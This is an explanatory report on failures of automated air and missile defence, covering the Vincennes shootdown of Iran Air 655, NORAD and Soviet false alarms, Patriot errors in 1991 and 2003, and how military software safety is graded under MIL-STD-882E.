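Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Vincennes's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Some of the crew later remembered hearing of a possible F-4 or F-14 at this point.

At 10:18, the identification supervisor looked at the airline schedule but did not match the track to the late flight. The aircraft was then at 2,500 feet.

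**10:19.** Vincennes sent its first warning, on a military frequency, when the airliner was 40 miles away at 4,000 feet.

At 10:20 the identification supervisor saw a military IFF code on his console and reported a possible F-14. In the same minute, one of the cruiser's two large guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointing at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the command centre.

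At 10:21, the captain, Will Rogers, told his superiors that he would engage the "F-14" at 20 miles unless it turned away. They agreed but told him to warn it first. Another officer, who had seen the aircraft climbing slowly, stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

At 10:22, the aircraft was 20 miles from the ship at about 10,000 feet. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft that would confirm it was a fighter. Around this time, some operators began saying that the aircraft was descending.

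At 10:23 the aircraft was 16 miles away, at a recorded height of 11,230 feet. The tactical information coordinator, one of the console operators who followed air tracks, was giving updates on the crew's internal voice network whenever he found a gap in the talk. Soon afterwards he reported that the aircraft was descending.

At 10:24, Rogers fired two missiles when the airliner was 10 miles away at 12,950 feet. The first hit it 8 miles from the ship at 13,500 feet, while the airliner was still climbing towards its assigned height of 14,000 feet.

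Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the possible threat. At first the Pentagon gave the public the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said the aircraft was diving, flying unusually fast and outside its air corridor. The ship's data tapes contradicted him on all three points.

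| | Ship's recorded data | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Civilian-type code 6760 throughout | Military code 1100, and a civilian-type code of 6675 |
| Vertical movement | Climbing throughout | Descending in the last minutes |
| Height at about 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet, in one operator's memory |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
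| Position | About 3.4 miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide | Not following the corridor as airliners usually did |

The recorded speed could not have identified the aircraft, since Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots. The radar operators also could not judge an aircraft's size. Altitude was more informative, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

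### A military code from somewhere else

IFF replies come in several modes. All aircraft can send Mode III, while only military aircraft send Mode II. Aegis attached only a Mode III code to the airliner's track. The Mode II code came from a separate control box, which an operator could use to query a chosen patch of sky.

The box listened for replies from a set distance, called a range gate, which did not follow a moving aircraft. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas, the box set the gate at that distance, and he had to move it by hand as the airliner flew on. Fogarty found that he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Layers of air near the sea surface were bending radio waves along the water that day and extending their range, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query. The supervisor then attributed the reply to the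 airliner.

This explanation fits the recorded data, although nobody identified the aircraft that replied. If it is right, a person misidentified Flight 655, and the equipment made that mistake easy. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the gate follow the selected track.

Crowe argued that the mistaken code had not been critical, because without it the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted no differently. But the F-14 label influenced later judgments. General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region, concluded that key members of the air-defence team were convinced from the moment of the label that the aircraft was an F-14, even though the code never reappeared.

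### Where the descent came from

Fogarty could not fully explain the reports of falling altitude. He called in a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress who are sure they know what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The tactical information coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking and that the officers were too distracted by the boats, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

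Iran dismissed the stress theory as not credible. Its lawyers pointed out that the consoles showed height in plain figures, and that the ship's radio warnings gave the correct, rising heights of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. The warnings are strong evidence that some operators were reading the data correctly. They do not rule out that others misread it, and not everyone reported a descent. The theory's weakness is that it could explain almost any mistake after the event.

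Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or read out only the range, which others took for altitude. This is plausible because in the last miles the range fell through 12, 11 and 10 nautical miles while the aircraft was at about 12,000 to 13,000 feet. Anyone who heard the range as thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist gives for the descent the coordinator reported. The aircraft had actually been gaining about 300 feet per mile. The mix-up cannot explain reports of a descent beyond 20 miles, if they were really made at that distance, because the range figure was then about twice the height in thousands of feet.

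Captain Rogers offered a third explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, tested it against the published data. Vincennes had given the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which shared tracks with Vincennes by data link, had given the same aircraft the number 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks as one object, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators to the change.

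Another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to a navy A-6 attack aircraft far to the south-east. Rogers said that he asked what 4474 was doing, and that an operator typed in the number and read out the details of the A-6, which was descending.

Fogarty's timeline includes part of this account. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots that the identification supervisor remembered, and the airliner never flew so fast. Fogarty stated that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred on the data link, but his finding concerned two aircraft sharing the number 4131, so it does not address Rogers's point about 4474.

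Dotterway concluded that the failure to tell the two aircraft apart mattered more than stress. The data do not fully support that conclusion. They show that one operator viewed the wrong track for five seconds, and that the track disappeared from the system about forty seconds later. One wrong reading could have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, but it could not have produced the repeated reports that followed. Confusion between range and height better explains the final reports, and the F-14 label helps explain why so few people questioned them.

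The often-quoted height of 7,800 feet comes from one operator's memory. Fogarty traced that memory to the falling wreckage, which passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

### Warnings the pilots could not use

Vincennes and Sides sent eleven warnings. Seven went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Of the four on the civilian distress frequency, only the last, which Sides sent with the airliner's code, identified the aircraft clearly enough for its pilots to know the warning was meant for them. Iran based its analysis of the warnings mainly on the inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport.

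The warning came 39 seconds before the aircraft was hit, by ICAO's timing, and the crew were speaking to air traffic controllers for 11 of those seconds. The range in Fogarty's timeline implies a little over a minute between the warning and the hit. Either way, the pilots had very little time to hear the message, understand it and turn. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with the climb to be listening to the distress frequency at all.

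The silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility. Warnings could also create danger. Less than a month earlier, an airliner had a near miss with another civilian aircraft after obeying instructions from the frigate USS Halyburton.

The American and ICAO inquiries confirm each other less than they seem to. Iran complained that ICAO had relied heavily on the American report for events aboard Vincennes and could not check much of it. The strongest evidence for the final minutes remains the ship's tapes, supported by what the crew of Sides saw.

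### Displays, training and command

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time summed up the leaked findings in the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

The large screens in front of Rogers showed each track's position, course and label, but could not show its current altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small screen at each console, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one figure and compare it with the next. Rogers did not usually read his own small screen, because he thought the operators were better at it, and he was watching the boats. His air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance but instead passed on what he heard. Crowe visited an Aegis mock-up and recommended that the large screen also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

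The recorded data support this criticism in part. The missing trend helps explain why wrong reports went unchallenged, but not why anyone made them.

Vincennes had also missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it departed in a hurry. But the navy had rated the ship at its highest level of readiness, and the crew had practised against missiles, fast boats and mass air attacks. In one exercise in the Philippines, they had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic.

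Experience in the Gulf could also mislead crews. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Yet controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July. A sailor who judged Gulf air traffic by these challenges would have greatly underestimated how much of it was civilian. Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live firings should send civilian codes and fly like airliners near simulated attackers.

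Rogers's own decisions were partly responsible. He gave his most experienced air-defence officer a wider role that included handling radio reports, and the less experienced man who ran the ship's air-defence team had not completed his qualification. Fogarty nevertheless judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and noted that Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles.

David Carlson, who commanded Sides, was far more critical. He wrote in 1989 that restraint was not Vincennes's "long suit" and that its crew wanted to show what Aegis could do. His own ship had the airliner on radar, and two of his operators thought it was a pilgrimage flight. Carlson decided it was no threat, partly because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. The comparison between the two ships is useful but limited, because the aircraft was flying towards Vincennes and would only pass Sides.

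The senior officers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent changed the outcome. Crowe doubted it, while Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crist has the better case, since a correct report of a steady climb would have removed one of the main signs of an attack. The Secretary of Defense punished nobody and withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had given the air-defence adviser. Iran and the United States agreed in 1996 to end Iran's case, according to the International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*.

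Aegis would not necessarily have spared the airliner if left to decide alone. A doctrine statement that used height and a civilian code might have spared it, but a statement to engage any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would have led to the same shot, even with perfectly accurate data.

### TADMUS

Fogarty asked the navy to study how stress affects crews on ships like Vincennes, and Crist wanted it to use battle simulations to measure those effects. The navy responded mainly with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through most of the 1990s. Researchers in San Diego worked mainly on displays, and a group in Orlando concentrated on training.

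The San Diego group first watched experienced officers handle simulated crises near a coast, where hostile and harmless aircraft mixed. Using the displays of the time, the officers periodically lost track of what was happening. The researchers then built a prototype that presented information the way officers seemed to reason. One panel plotted a track's height against its range over time, which made a climb or descent visible at once. Another listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what an aircraft was doing, so that an officer convinced of one explanation would still see the facts that did not fit it.

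Richard Kelly, Jeffrey Morrison and Susan Hutchins reported the main experiment in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996). Eight teams of experienced naval officers worked through simulated scenarios, using the existing displays either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, teams asked fewer questions to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant.

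None of these measures gives the rate of wrong engagements, the error that prompted the programme. More defensive action is good if the threats are real, but a safety case would also need evidence of how the teams treated airliners. Eight teams would have been too few to settle that question. Even if none had shot down a harmless aircraft, the true proportion of such teams that would do so could have been as high as 31%, with 95% confidence.

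The training research dealt with how people passed reports to each other. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to recognise signs of stress and to offer useful information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams improved and outperformed a control group. On Vincennes, however, the coordinator volunteered plenty of information, and it was wrong. Coordination training therefore also has to teach teams to check information.

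The effect of TADMUS on ships is harder to establish. Navy trainers adopted a team debriefing method from the programme, but there is no public evidence that the navy installed the full prototype on Aegis ships. Later displays show altitude more clearly, but this change may not have resulted from the experiments, because Fogarty and Crowe had asked for it before the programme began.

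## False alarms on land: missile warning computers and Patriot, 1979–2003

Some of the most detailed public inquiries into automated defence concern systems on land, namely the computers that warned the United States of nuclear attack and the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile. In most of these cases the machine was wrong and people had to notice, whereas on USS Vincennes the crew misread correct data from the computers. All of these systems used rule-based automation.

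### How the American warning system worked

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, collected warnings of attack in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars later detected the missile itself. Because the two types of sensor rely on different physical phenomena, something that causes a false detection in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

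NORAD's computers combined this data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about two a week. None of the threats turned out to be an attack, but officers called in more senior people on four of these occasions. In two of the four, the sensors had detected something real (a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch), while in the other two there was nothing in the sky.

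### November 1979: exercise data in the live system

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack, written for a test, entered NORAD's live computers. The displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America.

Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Jimmy Carter. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The test data had entered the system after the point where the sensors' direct lines branched off, so those lines still carried the real sensor data.

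Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. By then air-defence fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but no nuclear-armed aircraft moved.

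Brown first banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. The Air Force then built a separate $16 million test site with a working equivalent of the Cheyenne Mountain system. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged that the site should prevent a repeat, because engineers could now test software, including under heavy loads, away from the live system.

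### June 1980: a failed chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Within seconds the count rose to 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews nevertheless went to their aircraft and started the engines so they could escape if the attack was real.

The missile counts soon stopped making sense. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, records that the display at Strategic Air Command changed to 2,020 missiles after six minutes. Six minutes later the Pentagon's display showed 200, and then 220 that had supposedly landed. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

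A single faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission caused the false warnings. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false warnings they were sending.

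Hart and Goldwater found that three observations showed the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Only the first was an independent check. The other two worked because the fault was random, and they would have missed a fault that sent every post the same plausible attack data.

The bomber crews started their engines again on 6 June, after NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The Department of Defense reported that engineers had changed the software after the first alert to detect a repeat, but the change did not catch the error immediately. As in November, a test on the live system had caused an alert, and the sensors again showed no missiles.

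The system's design allowed one failed chip, which GAO later priced at 46 cents, to turn a routine line check into a warning of nuclear war. GAO put part of the blame on insufficient checks of outgoing messages. Engineers replaced the line check's false-attack format with an ordinary test message, added software to check that each message was sent as written, and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

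GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. The senators had the better evidence on the risk of an American launch, because the next step would have been a conference that included the president, and nobody had ever called one. But they also asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack during the confusion, and this could not be determined from the events of June.

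Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. An operator on USS Stark later turned off the audible missile warning because it sounded too often.

### September 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The usual explanation is that the satellite misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false.

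Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov first looked for visual confirmation of the launches. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov's own reasons were that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radars later showed nothing either, but they could not have detected the missiles until several minutes after launch, so they did more to confirm Petrov's decision than to inform it.

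Petrov therefore had less evidence than the American officers. He relied on a reasonable belief about how a war would begin rather than on a measurement, and that belief would have misled him in a real attack with only a few missiles.

Podvig's description of Soviet procedure makes it less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as the popular account claims. A confirmed alarm would have gone to the political and military leaders, who could then have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. The General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders gave the order itself. Several more people would therefore have had to accept the false alarm, and no explosions would have followed to confirm it. Podvig also warns that almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available, so most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs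 and interviews.

### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it killed 28 people and wounded 97, and that no Patriot missile was fired at it. In the terms used for ships, this was a missed threat. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software fault.

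Patriot looks for each new echo only in a small window around the position its software predicts. The prediction depends on the time, which Patriot's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds.

The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer had to cut it off, in effect after 23 binary places, which leaves 838,860/8,388,608. The error in each tenth of a second was

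0.1 − 838,860/8,388,608 = 0.000000095 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying the two gives an error of 0.34 seconds. bad.technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* puts the resulting shift in the search window at 687 metres, which implies a target speed of about 2,000 m/s. The error grows in proportion to the running time:

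| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search window at 2,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.027 | 55 m |
| 24 | 0.082 | 165 m |
| 100 | 0.343 | 687 m |

A shift of hundreds of metres means that the software was comparing a drifting time with a more accurate one. If it had converted every time in the same way, the clock's error would almost have cancelled when it subtracted one reading from the next.

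According to GAO, Patriot had never been used against Scuds before this war, and the army did not expect it to run continuously for long periods. Short tests could not reveal the fault, because an hour of running would have shifted the window by only about 7 metres. Testers could have found it without missiles or targets by leaving a computer on for several days and comparing its clock with a more accurate one.

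Two weeks before the attack, Israel sent the army data showing that Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. Engineers corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer every few hours would have kept the error small in the meantime.

### The Tornado, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so in self-defence because they believed the missile was coming straight at them.

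The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The board found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent on a routine approach to an allied base. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have carried some risk of missing an unexpected missile.

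The IFF query should have corrected the mistake. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery sent a Mode 4 query and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit instruments might not have shown the fault. There was no firm evidence that the equipment had answered any query during the flight. The RAF had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

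The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the board counted as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have saved this aircraft, because if the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, Mode 1 would have failed too.

The battery also lacked its main communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters through a radio link to a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

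Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would also have used up the time available to engage a real missile, and the crew had no independent evidence to help them decide which risk to take.

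US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but concluded that the rules were too weak to protect friendly aircraft. Together, these findings shift most of the responsibility from the crew to the people who wrote the rules, set the criteria and designed the training.

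### The F/A-18, and four thousand friends to one enemy

Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion, this time after classifying the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. The fullest official account is by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, which examined both shootings. Its complete report is classified, and its public summary contains little about the F/A-18. The summary does not make clear how far the crew was involved in the decision to fire, so the case is weak evidence about either automatic fire or human judgment.

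The board identified three factors that the shootings had in common. Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown this repeatedly, and the board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably share or match their tracks, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was also largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks.

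Iraq did not attack on that scale. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board gave the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1.

The system's error rate therefore depends heavily on how it is measured. For a pilot about to take off, the relevant figure is two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. For an operator deciding whether to believe an alert, it is two wrong engagements against nine correct ones, which means that almost one in five of the objects Patriot engaged was a friendly aircraft. Since the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, even an error rate of one in a million per observation could have produced these losses.

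### Can people supervise an automated weapon?

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, argued that people are poor supervisors of highly automated weapons. In his account, the computer takes over the tasks that kept operators busy and leaves them to watch for its mistakes, which people do badly when nothing happens for hours. They also lose practice in the work they would have to take over, and after many correct results they stop checking. When the computer finally makes a mistake, they may have a minute to notice it, understand it and intervene. A poorly trained crew can add so little that an officially supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice.

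The 2003 shootings support much of this. Patriot crews were trained to trust the software, and the crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong label that would probably have been corrected if they had waited briefly. But there is no sign that they were bored or inattentive. They saw the track, checked the IFF result and followed their rules. Their main difficulty was that almost all their information came from the system they were supposed to supervise.

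The missile warning errors are evidence against the broadest version of Hawley's claim, because people supervising automated systems correctly rejected false attacks in 1979, 1980 and 1983. The American officers could check the computer's output against direct sensor data, and all the supervisors had more time than a Patriot crew, since an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A ship's crew facing a sea-skimming missile is much more like a Patriot crew, with seconds to decide and often only the ship's own radar.

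The Defense Science Board thought the problem could be fixed. It recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended better links to other systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Some of these recommendations are clearly right. The British board identified missing training, and crews can practise recognising false alarms. The TADMUS experiments had already given some support for better displays.

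Hawley also wanted better training, so the disagreement is mainly about how much it can achieve. The conditions of 2003 would be very difficult to reproduce in a simulator. At a ratio of 4,000 to 1, only about one in 40 sessions of 100 tracks would contain a real attack. Instructors who want crews to practise shooting have to include many more attacks, which teaches crews to expect them. Giving operators more control can also introduce new errors, as it did on Vincennes. The board's measures would help most where they gave operators new information, such as another radar's track or a working IFF reply, and least where they only asked operators to watch the same display more carefully.

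Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most.

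The result gives some support to training and suggests that a brief introduction to a system could make users trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and they faced no approaching missile and had no officer waiting for an answer. A closer test of Hawley's argument would put trained crews through long, uneventful watches in a simulator, occasionally label a friendly aircraft as hostile, and count how often the crews stopped the engagement in time.

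## How weapon software is judged safe: hazard analysis, safety boards and safety cases

Engineers call a system reliable if it does what its specification requires, and safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A weapon can be reliable without being safe. In 2003, a Patriot computer applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles as written, but a British Tornado met those criteria and was misidentified as a missile. A weapon can also pose no danger to friendly forces yet fail to protect its crew. The Phalanx on USS Stark was in standby, so it endangered no passing aircraft, but it also did not engage the missiles that hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

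Testing software against its specification cannot reveal whether the specification itself allows unsafe behaviour. Safety engineers therefore start from the harm and work backwards to its possible causes. They developed the methods in this section for hardware and rule-based automation.

### The American standard

The US armed forces follow the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. Engineers list the hazards, then rate the severity and probability of the accident each could cause. They choose controls and check that they work. Before anyone is exposed to a hazard, a designated official must accept the remaining risk.

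An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The lower categories are critical, marginal and negligible. Combining severity with probability gives the level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
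| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone is rated at least medium risk unless engineers eliminate it, and training, warnings and doctrine do not count as elimination. The highest severity category begins at a single death, so it covers both shooting down a two-seat A-6 and shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board.

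The standard describes each probability level twice, for a single item and for a whole fleet, because a small risk per item adds up. If each gun had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a friendly aircraft during its life, a fleet of 900 guns would have a 59% chance of at least one such accident.

The department amended the standard on 27 September 2023. The amendment, Change 1, added the risk of harm to civilians (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The change followed a Pentagon plan that called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a full revision, revision F, still needed a recommendation and approval. MIL-STD-882E appears to remain in force, since the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*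 (2026), a set of local safety rules dated 1 May 2026, still cites it.

### Grading software by its control

Engineers can estimate how often a valve or relay fails from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, and every copy contains the same faults. The Patriot clock error of 1991, for example, grew the longer the computer ran, so the chance of a failure depended on how long crews left it on. The standard therefore grades each software function by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has, instead of relying on a failure probability.

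| Category | What the software does | Possible example on a ship | Work required if someone could die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | Automatic fire at a missile four seconds away | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | Automatic fire at a slow aircraft | Same as category 1 |
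| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups for each hazardous condition | A proposed engagement that an officer can check against other sensors | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | A planning display of usual air routes | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
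| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous equipment nor supplies safety information | Stores records | None |

For a potentially fatal hazard, categories 1 and 2 require the same work, so engineers must analyse the code of an automatic gun whether or not its operator has enough time to stop it from firing.

The boundary with category 3 matters more, because moving a function there removes the required analysis of its code. A programme short of time or money therefore has an incentive to overstate the crew's control. An officer's approval of each shot is not enough for category 3, which also requires redundant, independent sources of information. The Patriot crew in 2003 had almost no such sources, so their approval alone would not have justified the lower grade.

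If a programme skips the work required for the top grade, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. This stops a programme from treating missing evidence as a sign that the software is safe, but an official can still accept the risk with the work undone.

### One hazard, from causes to controls

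Suppose the hazard is that a ship in automatic mode fires at a friendly aircraft. This happens only if the aircraft's track meets the firing conditions, the identity check fails to protect it, and nobody stops the shot.

Each has known causes from earlier accidents. A track can meet the conditions because an aircraft is flying low towards the ship, or because the radar overestimates a helicopter's speed or follows an aircraft instead of the target behind it. An identity check can fail because of a broken IFF set, missing codes or a wrong label from another ship. The operator may have only seconds to act, or may see the same wrong label that the computer is using.

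Engineers draw these causes as a fault tree, which shows where one failure is enough and where several must coincide. They use the tree to find the minimum cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident, and they treat any set with only one failure as an urgent warning.

Navies do not publish the probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft pass within range during the ship's life while the system is in automatic. One in 1,000 meets the firing conditions, the identity check fails for one in 50 of those, and the operator is too late half the time. The chance of a wrong engagement on each pass is

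1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 1/100,000

and the chance of at least one in the ship's life is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 = 9.5%

On the example scale in the standard's appendix, a chance between 1% and 10% is "probable", so the risk is high. The chance would have to fall below 0.1%, about a hundredfold improvement, for the risk to be serious instead, and below one in a million for it to be medium.

The standard ranks controls by effectiveness. Eliminating the hazard comes first, but a ship that cannot fire at aircraft cannot provide air defence. Changing the design comes next, for example by narrowing the firing conditions, as the British board suggested for Patriot.

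Engineered safeguards, such as restricted firing arcs, come third. Phalanx already has stops that keep it from hitting its own ship. But a stop fixed to the ship turns with it, so it cannot protect an air corridor while the ship manoeuvres, and Vincennes was turning hard at 30 knots during its gun battle. To protect a corridor, software must keep recalculating the blocked arc from the ship's position and heading, and a navigation error could move the arc. The gun also cannot stop an enemy missile that approaches through a blocked arc.

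An interlock prevents firing until a separate condition is met, such as a captain turning a key. Interlocks fail when people bypass one because they are relying on another. Gabriel Soto, a navy weapons engineer, told a 2011 conference how a rocket fired accidentally on an aircraft carrier in July 1967. Two teams had each bypassed a safety device, believing the other device would still work. The resulting fire killed 134 people.

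A second identity check adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If it also failed one time in 50, independently of the first, it would cut the risk fiftyfold. If a quarter of the failures instead came from a shared cause, such as the loss of power suspected in the Tornado, both checks would fail together about once in 190 cases, and the second would cut the risk less than fourfold. A camera or another ship's radar would share fewer causes of failure with the first check than a second code from the same IFF set would.

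Warning devices rank fourth, and procedures and training come last. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when someone could die. A hold-fire command is partly an engineered safeguard, but it depends on a person to use it, and it works best if the crew sets it before friendly aircraft arrive. The crew of Vincennes would have had about 19 seconds to order the missiles they fired to abort, the time the airliner took to fly from 10 miles away to 8.

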